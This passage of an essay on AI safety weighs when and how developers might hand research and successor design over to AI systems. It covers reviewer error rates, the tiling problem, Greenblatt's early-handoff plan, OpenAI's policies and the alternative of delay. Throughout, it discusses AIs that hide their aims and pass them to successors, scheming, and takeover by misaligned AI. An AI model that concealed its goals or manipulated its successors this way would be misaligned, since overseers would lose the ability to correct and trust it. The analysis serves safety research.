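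Shared errors among the reviewers of a single generation are much more dangerous. A 2% risk might come from three reviewers who each independently miss 27% of fatal flaws, since 0.27³ ≈ 0.02. If the three are copies who miss the same flaws, the real risk is 27%. If every generation also introduced new flaws, a chain of ten generations would succeed with probability 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. Laboratories that used many copies of one reviewer could easily underestimate p this way.

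The risk might also rise, as in the third row, because each generation could be harder to understand than the last. But the reviewers would become more capable too, since the original imitators would only have to judge the first successor, which would then judge the second. People would have to hope that good judgment improved as quickly as the ability to deceive.

Later generations might also repair earlier mistakes. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but falls out after a large one, but doesn't know whether the comparison is accurate. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines deference as letting AIs do almost all the work of developing successors, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt similarly hopes that the first AIs given this role will be aligned,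 wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, which he calls a "Basin of Good Deference".

It seems plausible that honest mistakes could be repaired. A system that had slightly misunderstood its instructions might accept a correction, and would probably build a successor that also accepted corrections. But a system that was hiding its aims would try to pass them on to its successor, which is why some of the errors in the last row of the table are permanent.

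Greenblatt thinks that AIs with a good enough start would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a modest lead over other developers, such as one month. If there were ten generations of AIs and no failure could be repaired, a 90% chance overall would require each generation to succeed about 99% of the time. His estimate leaves out the risk that people hand over to AIs that are not good enough to begin with.

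### The tiling problem

Wyeth's hope that uploads could safely improve themselves depends on solving the tiling problem, which is how the original agent could trust all its later versions to keep similar goals (*Tiling Agents*, LessWrong). The name comes from the idea that an agent's properties should repeat from one version to the next, like tiles.

The original cannot check all of its successor's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out itself, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore needs some general reason to trust decisions it has not seen.

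Mathematicians can make the difficulty exact for an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share their axioms, it would be proving that its own proofs are always correct. Löb's theorem shows why this fails. For any statement S,

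if the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S

An agent that could prove the part in quotation marks for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 = 2 and that a deadly action is safe, so its proofs would be worthless. A consistent agent may still be able to trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only trust one with still weaker axioms, so the reasoning would weaken with each generation.

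People do not demand this kind of proof before they trust someone. A manager may hire an engineer much cleverer than herself because the engineer has a good record and recommendations from former colleagues. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes.

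Human imitations are not agents of this sort, because people do not consistently maximise a fixed measure of value and a faithful copy of a person would not either. The theory therefore offers little direct help to an imitated researcher deciding whether to approve a successor.

*Seeking Collaborators* describes a research project on tiling, which it presents as a question about when one intelligence can trust another. A set of properties tiles if, when both the predecessor and the successor have them, any modification is guaranteed to preserve them. Even if a complete theory showed that honesty and willingness to accept correction would last through every later generation, the imitators would first have to find out whether the successor had these properties or was pretending to.

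Proof becomes more valuable as the number of changes grows. Suppose a system modified itself a billion times and no later version could repair a mistake. For a 90% chance that nothing went wrong, the risk from each change could be only about one in ten billion. Human reviewers and imitations of them cannot be that certain of anything complicated.

### The case for an early handoff

Greenblatt recommends handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. He thinks they should probably be no more intelligent than top human experts, because more capable systems would be harder to oversee and more likely to be hiding dangerous aims. As an alignment target, he suggests that the AIs should do about as well as a diverse group of emulated safety researchers who are fairly virtuous. Faithful imitations of such a group would meet this target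 almost by definition.

Imitations would have to remain faithful for a very long time. Greenblatt expects the work after a handoff to amount to years or decades of human effort. He guesses that getting AIs to match top experts safely for a month is harder than extending this to a decade. For imitations, the extension may be harder, if Byrnes is right about frozen weights. Greenblatt tentatively thinks AIs could take over the work without learning as efficiently as top experts do, by using more data and their other advantages.

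A developer might prefer to wait for a more capable system that would do the safety work faster. Greenblatt answers that people would need at least a few months to prepare for a handoff, so the speed of the AIs matters less than it seems. If the remaining work would take people one year, AIs working 20 times as fast would finish in 18 days and AIs working 500 times as fast in less than a day, a difference of under three weeks. But if the work would take people 20 years, the slower AIs would need a year and the faster ones two weeks. Greenblatt adds that the slower AIs could themselves decide whether to hand over to faster ones.

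The AIs would also need some of the developer's lead, because keeping each generation trustworthy takes research that less careful rivals might skip. If T is the time the capability research would take at full effort, and t is the extra safety effort as a share of the capability effort, then the lead required is

t × T

For example, if capability research would take six months and safety work adds 50% to that time, the developer needs a three-month lead. A developer that used up its lead before the handoff would leave its AIs with none. The AIs might still gain time by persuading governments to act or by sharing their safety methods with rivals.

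*Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises a more detailed plan by Greenblatt and a co-author for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months over its rivals. The company would stop increasing its AIs' general capabilities once they reached the minimum level for a handoff. It would then spend most of its lead making the AIs trustworthy and good at safety research, and leave the rest of the lead for the AIs to use. Greenblatt and his co-author write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and they recommend the plan only for a company with very little time.

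They expect real companies to do worse, by increasing capabilities too quickly and then losing control of events without ever choosing to hand over. If OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent work to each day of human work doubled every four months, it would reach about 83 by March 2028, and people would be doing only slightly more than 1% of the work. The main reason to plan an early handoff is that human effort may soon be negligible whether or not anyone plans for it. But a small share of the hours can still matter a great deal if people spend them deciding whether to build the next system at all.

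How much time they would have is disputed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt and the host debated whether billions of superintelligent AIs could follow human-level AI within about a year. The host has been sceptical, partly because computing power and data from human experts might run short. If ten generations fit into one year, each would have about five weeks to check the next. Reviewers working 30 times as fast as people could do about three years' work in that time, but any test that had to run at ordinary speed would still have to finish within five weeks.

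### What OpenAI has said about its own plans

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Trusting such a system to design its successor would also require Clymer's second condition to hold, because OpenAI's target covers only what the system can do.

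OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists self-improvement among the three kinds of capability it tracks most closely, because it could create new challenges for human control. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company's policy and points to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

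Clymer's test compares agents with the people they would replace. The clause adds a comparison with competitors, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards than it had planned even if its own agents were no more trustworthy than before. This may be reasonable if a rival has already created the danger, but if several companies reason this way, they could lower their standards one after another.

Shared safety standards that covered self-improvement would give a company less reason to hand over early just because a rival might. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established".

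### Waiting, and staying at human level

The main argument for a late handoff is that people may be unable to reverse it if the system turns out to be hostile. If they wait and nothing goes wrong, they can still hand over a year later, with better evidence. Waiting also leaves time for a treaty, a rival's failure or luck to make the handoff unnecessary.

Waiting to hand over is also risky, because other developers could cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose a handoff today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and another year of research would reduce this to 15%. If other developers have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe during that year, waiting reduces the total risk to about 18%. If they have a 10% chance, waiting raises it to about 24%. People who agree about how dangerous a handoff would be can therefore disagree about when to do it, because they disagree about how much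 risk other developers pose.

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, which people often conflate. Handing over trust means putting AIs in a position where they could do enormous harm if they chose to. Handing over decisions means letting AIs determine what happens in practice, even if people formally approve it, as a grand vizier might run a kingdom for a child king. The draft predicts that powerful people will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. AIs could then have the power to take over the world while people were still slowing down the AIs' useful work.

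One commenter on the draft pointed out that a president who makes every decision, but bases it on an AI's briefings, has nearly handed over those decisions. The same would be true of a company whose staff chose successor AIs on the advice of AIs that imitate human reviewers. If only the imitators had read all the evidence, the staff could overrule them but would seldom have grounds to.

Another commenter found the idea of handing over trust too vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but people do not usually say that the shareholders have handed over trust to them. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight and how many checks and balances there are, and whether one AI holds power or several competing ones share it. By that standard, a varied group of imitators watching one another would depart much less from present arrangements than a single powerful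 successor would.

Greenblatt commented that it may be right to give up control even when there is a serious chance the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Someone replied that people should not treat this as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. The draft suggests that in an ideal world, people might never hand over trust, if AIs could reliably watch each other.

Avoiding an early handoff would require a way to hold every developer back. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the scenario, describe a verified deal between the two countries, followed by a cautious decade in which people work on alignment and keep the process reversible. Life would still change enormously during the delay, because AI would drive extremely rapid economic growth.

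During such a delay, people could keep human-level imitations in charge of research and give them better tools, such as proof checkers, simulators and programs for finding mistakes, without building a general successor. Greenblatt thinks that making AIs extremely good at narrow skills such as mathematical proof could speed up safety work without increasing the risks as much, although some other skill would soon become the bottleneck. If tools did 60% of the work instantly, research could go at most 2.5 times as fast. That might be enough with ten years available, but it would be of little use to a company with a three-month lead.

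A company could also stop at human level on its own. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* includes the option of pausing, letting rivals overtake, and giving them whatever safety research the company produces. This would show governments that the company took the danger seriously. Greenblatt and his co-author think a company's leaders would be quite unlikely to agree. If they did, the rival that overtook them would decide when to hand over, and it might not use the research well.
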